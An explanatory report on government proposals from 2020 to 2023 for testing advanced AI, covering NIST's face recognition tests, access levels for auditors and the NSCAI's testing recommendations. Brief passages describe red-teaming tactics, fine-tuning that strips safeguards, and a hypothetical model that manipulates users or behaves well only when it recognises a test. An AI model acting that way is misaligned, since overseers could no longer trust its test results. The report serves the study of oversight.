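# Proposals for governments to measure and test advanced AI, 2020 to 2023

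## What measuring and testing AI means, and what governments lacked in 2020

Measuring and testing AI means finding out, by observation and experiment, what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Companies that build AI systems do this all the time, but in 2020 governments mostly did not. Over the next three and a half years, researchers, official commissions, standards bodies, campaigners and some of the companies themselves proposed ways for governments to do so. In November 2023 Britain founded an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States announced its own the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

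### How developers make a foundation model

The later plans deal mostly with foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which they or others can then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

A foundation model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters) that turn an input into an output. Developers do not write its rules by hand. During pre-training, they feed the network text with a piece missing, such as "I like ___ sprouts" (an example from Bommasani and colleagues), compare its prediction with the right answer, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After billions of these corrections, the network has learned a good deal about language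 and the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, states that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards and costs much less, continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

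An AI model's abilities come from training, not from a design document, so even its developer has to test it to find out what they are. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. It could take on a new task from just a description in plain English, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained it to do that or expected it to.

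### Compute, and why more of it has meant more capability

Compute means either the processing power available for training or running a model, or the total number of calculations the job takes. It became more important in 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported results from training many language models, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights. The models' error in predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve as model size, the amount of training text and compute increased. Details of the network's shape, such as its depth, mattered much less.

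The curve is shallow. On their figures, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21 per cent. It was attractive because it looked dependable. Before paying for a far larger training run, a company could estimate how much it would lower the error. But the curve is still a pattern in data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slope changes from one experimental setting to another. A smooth fall in average error also does not show which abilities will appear at which size, which is the puzzle that the title of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) refers to.

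Companies put more compute into training because they expected it to produce more capable models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2024, or doubled roughly every six months. More recent improvements have come increasingly from fine-tuning methods and from compute used while the model is answering, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The size of a training run is therefore probably a less reliable guide to capability now than it was in 2020.

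### Measurement, evaluation, audit and inspection

Suppose that people have begun asking a chatbot about their symptoms, and a health ministry wants to know whether the advice is safe.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. This broad definition covers both scoring the chatbot's answers and counting how many people ask for them, so the ministry is measuring when it does either. Monitoring means repeating the measurement so that changes show up. If the company updates the chatbot in March, the January figures describe a version that is no longer available.

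A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method that anyone can use to compare models. Questions from a medical licensing exam could serve as one. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they become outdated, and some models have been trained on the test questions. Even a score that isn't inflated in this way can mislead, because a chatbot that passes the exam may still give bad advice to a parent who leaves out a key symptom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results poorly predict real-world performance.

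Model evaluation is the broader term. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) use it for any empirical assessment of a model's properties, including both the exam and a trial in which doctors talk with the chatbot and grade its answers. For the most serious harms, they distinguish two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous capability evaluation would test whether the chatbot is able to do harm, such as by giving workable instructions for making a biological weapon. An alignment evaluation would test whether it is inclined to use its abilities to do harm, perhaps by manipulating a patient who wants to end the conversation. Shevlane and colleagues expect alignment to be harder to test, because the model has to behave well across a range of situations that no tester can list in advance.

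In red teaming, people try to make the system fail. A red teamer might pose as a patient who lies about her age, or split a request for a lethal dose into four innocent-looking questions. A single success proves that the weakness exists, but not how often ordinary patients will run into it, which the ministry's scoring exercise was meant to measure.

An audit brings in someone from outside the development team to support a judgement about the system or the company. In *Examining the Black Box* (2020), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that people used the word for two different activities. One is a narrow test of a single hypothesis, usually by outsiders without the company's help. For example, they might send the chatbot the same symptoms under different names and see whether the advice changes. The other is a full examination of a system against the law, which the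 institute prefers to call regulatory inspection. An inspector from a medicines regulator could read the company's policy on medical questions, interview the staff who apply it, and then test the chatbot. The institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) adds that regulators need explicit legal powers for this, and technical staff of their own. With those powers, an inspector can require the company to hand over files that an outside auditor could only request.

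### What a tester can learn at each level of access

A tester with an ordinary customer account sees the same product as the public, including its safety filters. That may suit the health ministry, because patients use the filtered product. But when the chatbot refuses a question, the tester cannot tell whether the model could answer it without the filters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of messages can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result. The tester also finds any danger only after the product has been released.

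An application programming interface, or API, lets a computer program send the questions and collect the replies. A tester can then ask twenty thousand questions instead of twenty, or repeat one question fifty times with small changes to see how much the answers vary. Testers still call this black-box access, because they see only what goes in and what comes out. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stress that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can never show that there is none. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also the minimum that any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. These positions are compatible, since an audit can require querying even though querying cannot rule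 out every failure.

Some developers let a tester fine-tune the model on examples the tester chooses. This helps the tester find out whether a model that refuses to answer a question has the knowledge to answer it. If a chatbot declines to discuss lethal doses, then discusses them fluently after a little extra training on other material, it already had the knowledge. The check matters because refusals can be fragile. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed a language model's safeguards almost entirely. But if a model still fails after fine-tuning, the tester can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or the examples were the wrong ones.

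A tester with white-box access has the model's weights, or a secure connection that allows the same operations, and can follow what happens inside the network. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users' political views. A tester with only an API can collect conversations and look for flattery in them. With the weights, the tester can also check whether the model's internal states represent the user's politics at all. If they do not, that is much better evidence that this kind of flattery will not occur. However, the techniques are immature, and testers still have to request the training data and the company's own test results separately. Deeper access also makes it easier for a model to leak, so Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Some companies publish the weights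 for anyone to download, which gives testers this access but cannot be undone.

Testers can be given any of these depths of access before a model is released, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back, but they often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with two models from the American company Anthropic in 2025, while 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under a European Union code of practice. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run the tests they already have but cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Testers also cannot learn before release what the public will do with the model, and the company may alter it again after they test it.

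### Four questions for any proposal

Plans for government testing that sound alike can differ in what the government would measure, who would do the measuring, what access they would have, and what would follow from the result. For the chatbot, the government could measure the model, its effect on patients, or the number of clinics that have bought it. Civil servants could do the work, or a university, or the developer under instruction. Whittlestone and Clark mention uses for the results as mild as deciding which research to fund, whereas Shevlane and colleagues want worrying results to delay or halt a training run. These choices also constrain one another, since a test meant to block a dangerous release is useless if the tester's access begins on release day.

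### The position in 2020

In June 2020 OpenAI offered access to its GPT-3 models through an API and did not release the weights. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few others could afford to run models that large, and the company could cut off anyone who misused them. OpenAI gave access to approved customers and, through an academic programme, to a very limited number of researchers, while tens of thousands more applied. The announcement mentions no arrangement for governments.

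Universities could not build equivalent models to study instead. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at 650 notable models and identified those that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In early 2022, the largest freely downloadable language models were still ten to a hundred times smaller than those in industry, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*.

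Whittlestone and Clark wrote in 2021 that governments got their information about AI by means such as convening experts, and that these were "too ad-hoc and slow". They accepted that a one-off meeting is sometimes the best tool, especially when very little is known, but argued that without continuous monitoring a government often cannot tell which meeting to call. Theirs is an advocate's account, since they were arguing for new public spending and Clark worked at Anthropic, and it includes no survey of what governments did. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which approached the subject differently, supports part of their account. It found in April 2020 that regulators had no developed method for inspecting an algorithm.

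Whittlestone and Clark also note an exception, NIST, which in 2019 published test results for more than a hundred face recognition systems, showing that many performed unevenly across demographic groups. So at least one government agency already knew how to test AI products in bulk, though on a narrow task where each answer was clearly right or wrong.

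## How the US standards agency NIST tested AI before 2023

NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, and its mission is to promote American industrial innovation. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* notes that NIST is not a regulator. It cannot require a company to submit a product for testing or ban a product that performs badly, so companies enter its tests voluntarily.

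NIST began testing AI in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its planning document *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021). Most of these evaluations measured accuracy, or how well accuracy held up when the data became noisier or less familiar. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST gives research teams the same documents and search requests, and human assessors judge whether the documents each system finds are relevant. NIST's speech evaluations have included recognising who is speaking and which language they are using. The results are comparable because all participants in an evaluation attempt the same task and NIST scores them in the same way.

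### The face recognition test, step by step

Face recognition software does one of two jobs. In verification, it compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, it searches a database of photographs for a match. Either way, the software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for each pair. A score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

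NIST's programme for testing face recognition software dates from 1994. By 2017 the Face Recognition Vendor Test had become a standing test that developers could enter at any time, under rules set out by Grother and Ngan (2017) in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification*. Any organisation in the world could take part for free after signing an agreement. Developers submitted their software as compiled code, wrapped in a standard interface so that NIST's program could call every entry in the same way. NIST did this black-box testing on its own machines, without receiving the human-readable source code.

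NIST then followed five steps in order: validation, timing, full evaluation, report generation and publication (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). Validation only checked that the software gave the same outputs at NIST as it had on the developer's computers. The timing step removed slow entries, and the 2017 rules allowed about one second to process a photograph. In the full evaluation, NIST ran the software on its own photographs and counted the errors.

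Developers never saw the photographs NIST used in its tests. If they had, they could have adjusted their software until it did well on those pictures and perhaps on no others. GCN (2018), a trade publication, listed six kinds of photograph, including visa photos, mugshots, selfies and images from child exploitation cases. NIST supplied no training images and prohibited the software from learning from the test images as it ran. Developers can also get some hints about the hidden images from a series of published scores, so by 2019 NIST accepted only one entry from each developer every four months. Grother and colleagues warned that if a program tried to contact an outside server, NIST would stop all tests for the organisation that submitted it and delete that organisation's reports.

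After testing, NIST published each algorithm's error rates and speed under the developer's name, alongside its competitors' results. Government buyers could use the ranking to choose a better product, but NIST had no leverage beyond publication, so a company with a poor score could keep selling.

### The December 2019 demographic study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the best-known study from this system, examined whether the software works equally well for everyone. The researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from working US government systems: police mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. The mugshot records included race. The other records gave only country of birth, so the researchers used 24 countries with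 little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

They counted two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the software takes two people for one, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise the same person in two photographs. For a threshold T, the rates are:

- false match rate = different-person pairs scoring T or more ÷ all different-person pairs
- false non-match rate = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

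Raising T makes the first rate fall and the second rise, so neither figure means much without the other.

For the largest experiment, the researchers used mugshots to set a threshold for each of 126 verification algorithms, so that it wrongly matched no more than 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people. They then ran the algorithms at those thresholds on 195 billion pairs of different people from the 24 countries. Real systems also nearly always use one threshold for everybody. Many academic studies had instead compared groups at equal false match rates, which hides any difference in false matches.

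False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the immigration photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. One algorithm had a false match rate of 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times as high. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

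Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, and a few identification algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. Both results suggest that developers can reduce differences between groups. Grother and colleagues thought training data might partly explain the differences but did not test for causes.

Suppose a door lock wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors from group A and 1 in 100 from group B, a hundredfold difference, when each impostor uses a pass stolen from someone in their own group. An average can hide this difference. If only 1 per cent of the test comparisons involve group B, the overall false match rate is about 1 in 5,000. The building's owner could raise the match threshold until B's rate falls to 1 in 10,000, but the lock would then turn away more legitimate users from both groups. Those rejections may be the only errors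 anyone notices if impostors almost never try the door.

The study also had limits, most of which the researchers stated. It tested prototypes that companies had chosen to submit, which were not necessarily the products they sold. It left out cameras, surveillance footage and the people who review a computer's suggested matches. The researchers therefore advised anyone running such a system to measure its accuracy on their own images. They also noted that nobody had ever formally specified how large a demographic difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics, so NIST had no threshold for judging whether a difference it reported, such as a factor of 100, was acceptable.

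NIST had some influence on developers through what it chose to publish. It had been giving them demographic results since 2017, but Grother and colleagues acknowledged that a prime reason developers entered its face recognition tests was to reduce false non-matches overall. They planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across demographic groups.

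### The 2020 Act and the Risk Management Framework

Congress gave NIST a broader task in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. The Act directed the agency to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias, and to develop, within two years, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It did not give NIST the power to require companies to submit products for testing.

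In its 2021 plan, NIST described its statutory duty as advancing research on how to measure and assess AI, including methods and standards for testing. It did not believe that any single method could measure all of AI, and it could not take on every application, so it planned to develop evaluations where the need was greatest. It had working tests for accuracy and, in face recognition and text retrieval, for bias. It was still doing research on safety, partly because people use the word to mean many different things.

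NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, under govern, the company behind the symptom chatbot from the previous section decides who is responsible for the chatbot's risks and who has the authority to withdraw it. Under map, it works out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as a parent leaving out a key symptom. Under measure, it chooses ways to assess those risks and applies them. Under manage, it decides which risks to fix, which to accept and whether to release the chatbot. The company is meant to repeat the work as the chatbot and its uses change.

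Testing falls mostly under "measure", one of the framework's four functions. ConstantX's *NIST AI RMF (AI 100-1)*, a page from a company that sells AI testing, places the company's service mainly within that function and leaves another, "govern", out of scope.

A company can follow the whole framework without producing a result that anyone else can use. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines testing as determining a measurable characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. The face recognition test fits that definition, but the framework does not, because organisations that follow it choose their own procedures for measuring risks. One chatbot company might ask doctors to grade 5,000 conversations while its competitor scores its own chatbot's answers to an exam. Both would be following the framework, but a health ministry could not compare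 their results. Knowing that a company uses the framework would help the ministry understand how the company is managed, but not how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The framework is also voluntary, so companies can choose not to use it.

The framework covers who should act on a bad result, which the face recognition test left out. But turning its aims into tests is a separate job, and in 2025 NIST was still pointing out that concepts such as reliability and explainability had to become measurable variables.

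### Why language models strain the face recognition design

Face recognition software can be checked against known answers, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. There is no single correct answer against which to check a chatbot's reply to a worried parent's medical question. Two doctors may grade the reply differently, and a reply that is harmless for most patients may leave out a warning that a particular patient needs.

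Test photographs are also easier to choose than test inputs for a language model. NIST took its photographs from visa and border systems similar to those where governments use the software, so its error rates were a reasonable guide to performance there. People can type anything into a language model, and each reply can take the conversation in a new direction. NIST describes a combinatorial explosion of things to test in complex AI systems, and says some characteristics of systems based on large language models probably cannot be established with complete certainty.

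NIST's face recognition rules required a program to give the same output for the same input, regardless of what it had processed before. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and each reply depends on the conversation so far. Repeating a question therefore produces different answers, which makes the models harder to rank.

Keeping the test data secret would also have been harder with GPT-3. NIST could keep its test photographs secret because developers sent it their software. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers, so a government tester using the API would have had to send the test questions to the company, which could have trained later models on them. Moving the model to NIST would have avoided this, but NIST had no power to demand the model's weights, and OpenAI would have had to trust the agency with them. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes.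 The machines that Grother and Ngan listed in 2017 had 192 gigabytes of main memory, and their graphics processors had 12 gigabytes each, though NIST could have bought larger machines.

The hardest problem in testing is accounting for people who want the system to fail, and face recognition tests had underestimated it. Testers had traditionally simulated impostors by pairing people at random. Grother and colleagues found that pairing people of the same age, sex and country raised the false match rate more than tenfold. A thief choosing a stolen passport would also look for an owner who matched in these ways, so random pairing had made the software look much safer than it was. The researchers could approximate an unsophisticated thief with these three facts about each person, but nobody has a comparable list of ways to coax dangerous instructions out of a language model. A low error rate on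 ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about what a determined user could obtain.

The design still suits some language model tasks, such as answering exam questions, which have right answers, and writing programs, where a computer can check whether the code runs. Sealing the test data also helps prevent models from training on the questions. Through TREC, NIST also had long experience of organising human judgements about text. But the later proposals were most concerned with dangerous capabilities and harmful inclinations, for which an answer key is hardest to write and observing ordinary use is least informative.

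### NIST's testing work since 2023

NIST has since pursued both approaches: common tests with sealed data, and general guidance that organisations adapt for themselves. By March 2026, it had divided AI testing between its Information Technology Laboratory, which had long run the face recognition tests, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute (NIST, 2026). It was also revising its Risk Management Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

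The 2025 draft standard covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Evaluation is the broadest of the four, and testing is one way of doing it. Verification means checking whether developers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets a particular user's needs. A chatbot that answers in under two seconds and cites a source, as specified, could pass verification but fail validation because a clinic's patients cannot understand it. NIST proposed a general framework for choosing methods instead of prescribing particular ones, because it thought the field was changing too quickly. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed this standard as an outline, although a companion draft on documentation had been written in full. Once NIST submits a finished draft to the international standards bodies, it will have no more say over the result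 than any other contributor.

The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July 2026, is much closer to the old face recognition test. Developers volunteer their models, NIST runs them on sealed data, and a public leaderboard gives the scores under each model's name. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three opening tasks, in all of which a model receives text and an image and replies in text:

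| Task | Trials | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

These tasks are narrow and have answers that NIST can score, even if the models attempting them are general-purpose. The programme opened with results from a single model. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though it hopes that many more tests will make some generalisation possible.

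Two weeks later, NIST released a draft that took the opposite approach. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, starting from what they want to find out. The finished assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, puts a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to assess. NIST intends the framework to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent, and took comments until 6 October 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A clinic could use it to find out whether a chatbot suits its own patients, which a national leaderboard would not show. But a second clinic could choose different events, and a health ministry would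 then have to persuade both clinics to run the same ones before it could compare their chatbots.

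## The National Security Commission on AI and military-style testing, 2019 to 2021

Unlike NIST, which tested products that companies chose to submit, the American armed forces test equipment because they are about to buy it and their crews will depend on it. Between 2019 and 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary federal body, proposed adapting this kind of testing to AI.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice-chair. Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were also members. Their companies sell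 computing services to the government, so some commissioners had a commercial interest in how much AI it adopted.

The final report, published in March 2021, offered the President and Congress a strategy for "winning the AI era", with draft laws and executive orders attached. NSCAI wanted the Defense Department to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025. Testing was partly a means to that end. The commission expected that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them.

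### Justified confidence

The testing proposals are in the report's seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. Its central term comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds as dependence on the system increases. An operator's trust alone does not count as grounds, because people tend to trust machines too much or too little.

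The level of confidence needed in a system depends on how it will be used. In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI accepted that a commander in combat might reasonably use a system that offered an immediate advantage, even if it could fail. In other cases, with lives at risk, a commander might want the highest assurance before using a system.

A traditional weapons programme starts from a written requirement, such as the distance at which a radar must detect an aircraft. Developmental testers check whether the system meets it. Operational testers then check whether ordinary crews can use the finished system in realistic conditions. Engineers can also often predict how a system will perform between the points they test. A radar that detects an aircraft at 80 and 100 kilometres will almost certainly detect it at 90. Image recognition software is less predictable. It may find a truck in two photographs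 and miss it in a third that looks much the same to a person.

NSCAI concluded that traditional TEVV "is not sufficient" for AI and that the government needed "an entirely new type". The chapter gives only brief support, mainly that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence and that those limits are hard to locate in advance. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a version of the framework behind the chapter, gives more reasons. One is that armed forces will connect AI systems in chains. Software that tracks objects may feed software that ranks targets, which feeds software that assigns weapons. Each system can pass its own test while the chain fails, and improving one model can make the whole chain worse.

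The draft report's chapter on autonomous weapons is more reassuring, as NSCAI judged existing Defense Department procedures capable of ensuring that such weapons are safe and reliable. Under a 2012 directive, senior leaders must approve lethal autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they are fielded. The two chapters are compatible if the approval procedures are sound and the test methods need replacing, but officials still depend on testers for the information they use to approve a weapon.

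### The testing recommendations

The commission's first recommendation on testing was that the Defense Department adopt a TEVV framework and culture in which testing continues for as long as a system is in use. Testing would begin when officials write the requirements, continue through development and maintenance, and include monitoring the system as it runs. Suppose the Air Force tests truck-finding software in July and the first snow falls in November. The July test did not cover these conditions, but a monitor could detect that the incoming pictures had changed. Horvitz and colleagues note that this monitoring uses bandwidth, computing and storage. NSCAI warned that it can also give spies a new way into the system.

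The commission also wanted testing tools to be more readily available across the department, along with new or updated "live, virtual, and constructive" test ranges. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people use simulators, and in a constructive test the people are simulated too. Testers could put a simulated drone through thousands of ambushes before risking a real drone in an exercise, though the results would depend on how accurate the simulation was. Horvitz and colleagues also suggested sharing red teams, because few people had the skills.

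The final chapter also recommends that the department restructure the processes behind its requirements for designing, developing and testing systems, an item missing from the January draft's summary of the testing package. This matters for testing because a tester who works from requirements cannot start without a usable one.

NSCAI asked the federal government to spend more on research into how to test AI and make it more secure, robust and interpretable, in effect admitting that the new kind of TEVV did not yet exist.

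The last testing recommendation was that NIST provide standards, performance metrics and tools, and update them regularly. Agencies had no common metrics for judging whether an AI system would perform as intended. NIST was to lead the work with experts from industry, universities and government.

All of this was meant for systems that national security agencies build, buy or use. The government would test them for its own purposes, could write the access it needed into its contracts, and could refuse to field a system that did badly. If a company released a chatbot to the public, the Defense Department's new framework would not apply unless the department wanted to use it. NIST's metrics might have helped other testers, but the commission's testing proposals gave no agency the job of checking commercial models before release. (Its separate call for a national AI research infrastructure was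 about access to computing.)

### What 299 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose the truck-finding software must miss fewer than 1 truck in 100, and the test must establish this with 95 per cent confidence. The testers show it *n* photographs, each containing a truck, and it finds every truck. How large must *n* be?

If the software really missed 1 truck in 100, its chance of finding the truck in any one photograph would be 0.99. Its chance of finding all of them in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that unacceptable software rarely passes by luck:

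- 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05
- *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a miss. The 95 per cent means that software with a true miss rate of 1 per cent or more would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this particular software has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the testers want to rule out. Ruling out 1 failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about three million. Even software that misses only 1 truck in 200, half the rate the requirement allows, has about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. If the testers decided in advance to allow one miss, they would need 473 trials.

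The calculation depends on several assumptions. The task, finding trucks in aerial photographs, has to stay the same, and so does the software, since an update produces a system that nobody has tested. The trials have to be independent. If all 299 photographs are frames from one video of one truck, the testers have something closer to a single trial. The photographs also have to represent those the software will process in use. Horvitz and colleagues warn that a test set may not be representative, for example because the lighting may differ in the field. Finally, everyone has to agree on what counts as a miss, including in cases where a tree hides half the truck.

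With a general-purpose model, the assumption of a fixed task fails first. The same model might summarise intelligence reports and write software, and 299 good summaries are no evidence of how well it writes software. Without a fixed task, testers also have no defined set of uses to sample representatively, and they may disagree about what counts as a failure, as with a chatbot's medical advice. Independence between trials is easier to preserve, at least for short questions, because the tester can start a new conversation each time.

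A failure rate that would be tolerable in a truck-finder gives very little protection against a deliberate attacker who can keep trying. If a model gives a forbidden answer to 1 in every 100 attempts at tricking it, then by the same arithmetic, someone who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

An agency can meet most of the assumptions again by giving the model a narrower job. For example, if it uses one fixed version of a model only to copy part numbers from maintenance records, it can sample real records, count the errors and apply the 299-trial rule. The result would apply only to that use.

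### What the Defense Department carried out

Two years after the commission reported, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined how the Air Force was testing AI. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) endorsed the commission's call for continuous testing but found little of it in place. The Air Force tested AI with "ad hoc and bespoke" methods. The Pentagon's office for operational testing had not published formal department-wide guidance on AI, and nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes.

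The Pentagon had made some progress. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had set up a community of AI testers, and in 2022 the Air Force helped create a proving ground for AI and autonomy at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. But the Air Force had little AI to test. It had not yet bought any modern AI through a standard major acquisition programme, and most of its AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems.

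The committee called it a "fundamental and persistent challenge" to know which requirements to test an AI system against. The commission's recommendation on requirements was meant to help, but reorganisation cannot produce requirements that nobody knows how to write. The committee also found no metrics for assessing how large foundation models affect the various applications built on them.

The Department of Defense issued formal guidance later, in 2025. In its guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the department asks developmental testers to help make requirements testable and to check that those requirements can support a workable test programme. A second guidebook, on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), covers continuous testing, adversarial testing, the mix of live, virtual and constructive tests, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor steps in when a system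 leaves safe limits. Much of this matches what the commission had asked for, although the match alone does not prove that the commission caused it. In March 2025, between the publication of the two guidebooks, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was still urging the department to establish a testing framework across the armed forces.

Staffing and monitoring have lagged too. The commission had warned that agencies would not fully adopt its practices without full-time staff for responsible AI. Citing an audit by Congress's watchdog, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Civilian agencies face a similar difficulty with continuous testing. ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that NIST's centre for AI standards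 considered the monitoring of AI after deployment still fragmented.

### What weapons testers have that model testers lack

Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, divide AI testing into four schools: TEVV, benchmarks, methods borrowed from psychology, and "evals", which look for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. They consider evals the school closest to AI developers and the furthest from TEVV.

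Weapons testers work from requirements written before the results come in, and an official can withhold approval if a weapon falls short. But if a tester reports that an AI model completed 12 of 30 hacking tasks, and nobody decided beforehand how many would be too many, the developer can release the model and call the result reassuring. Military testing also has established institutions. The National Academies credit the Air Force's record to 75 years of trained test staff, dedicated organisations and sustained funding, and maintain that the same basic engineering principles apply to AI.

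The reply is that requirement-based testing finds only the failures that someone thought to rule out. An agency that buys a model to summarise reports will write requirements about summaries, and testing those requirements will not reveal that the model can also help design a weapon. Evals are meant to find abilities like this that nobody asked for. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, adds the problem of misalignment, which it treats as an open scientific problem for defence testers. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, passing 299,000 trials instead of 299 would not make the results more convincing.

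The reply is right about the statistics, but much of the institutional case still holds. Even without a fixed task, an agency can employ testers who are independent of the developer and write down in advance which results would stop a purchase. But institutions are not enough by themselves. The National Academies praised the Air Force's strong test culture, yet the Air Force was still improvising its AI tests in 2023.

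The Defense Department now faces both sides of this argument as a customer. In August 2026 it added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). It therefore now buys general-purpose models of the kind that companies also sell to the public. A bipartisan Senate bill, reported that October, would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

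## Algorithm audits and regulatory inspection, a rival approach

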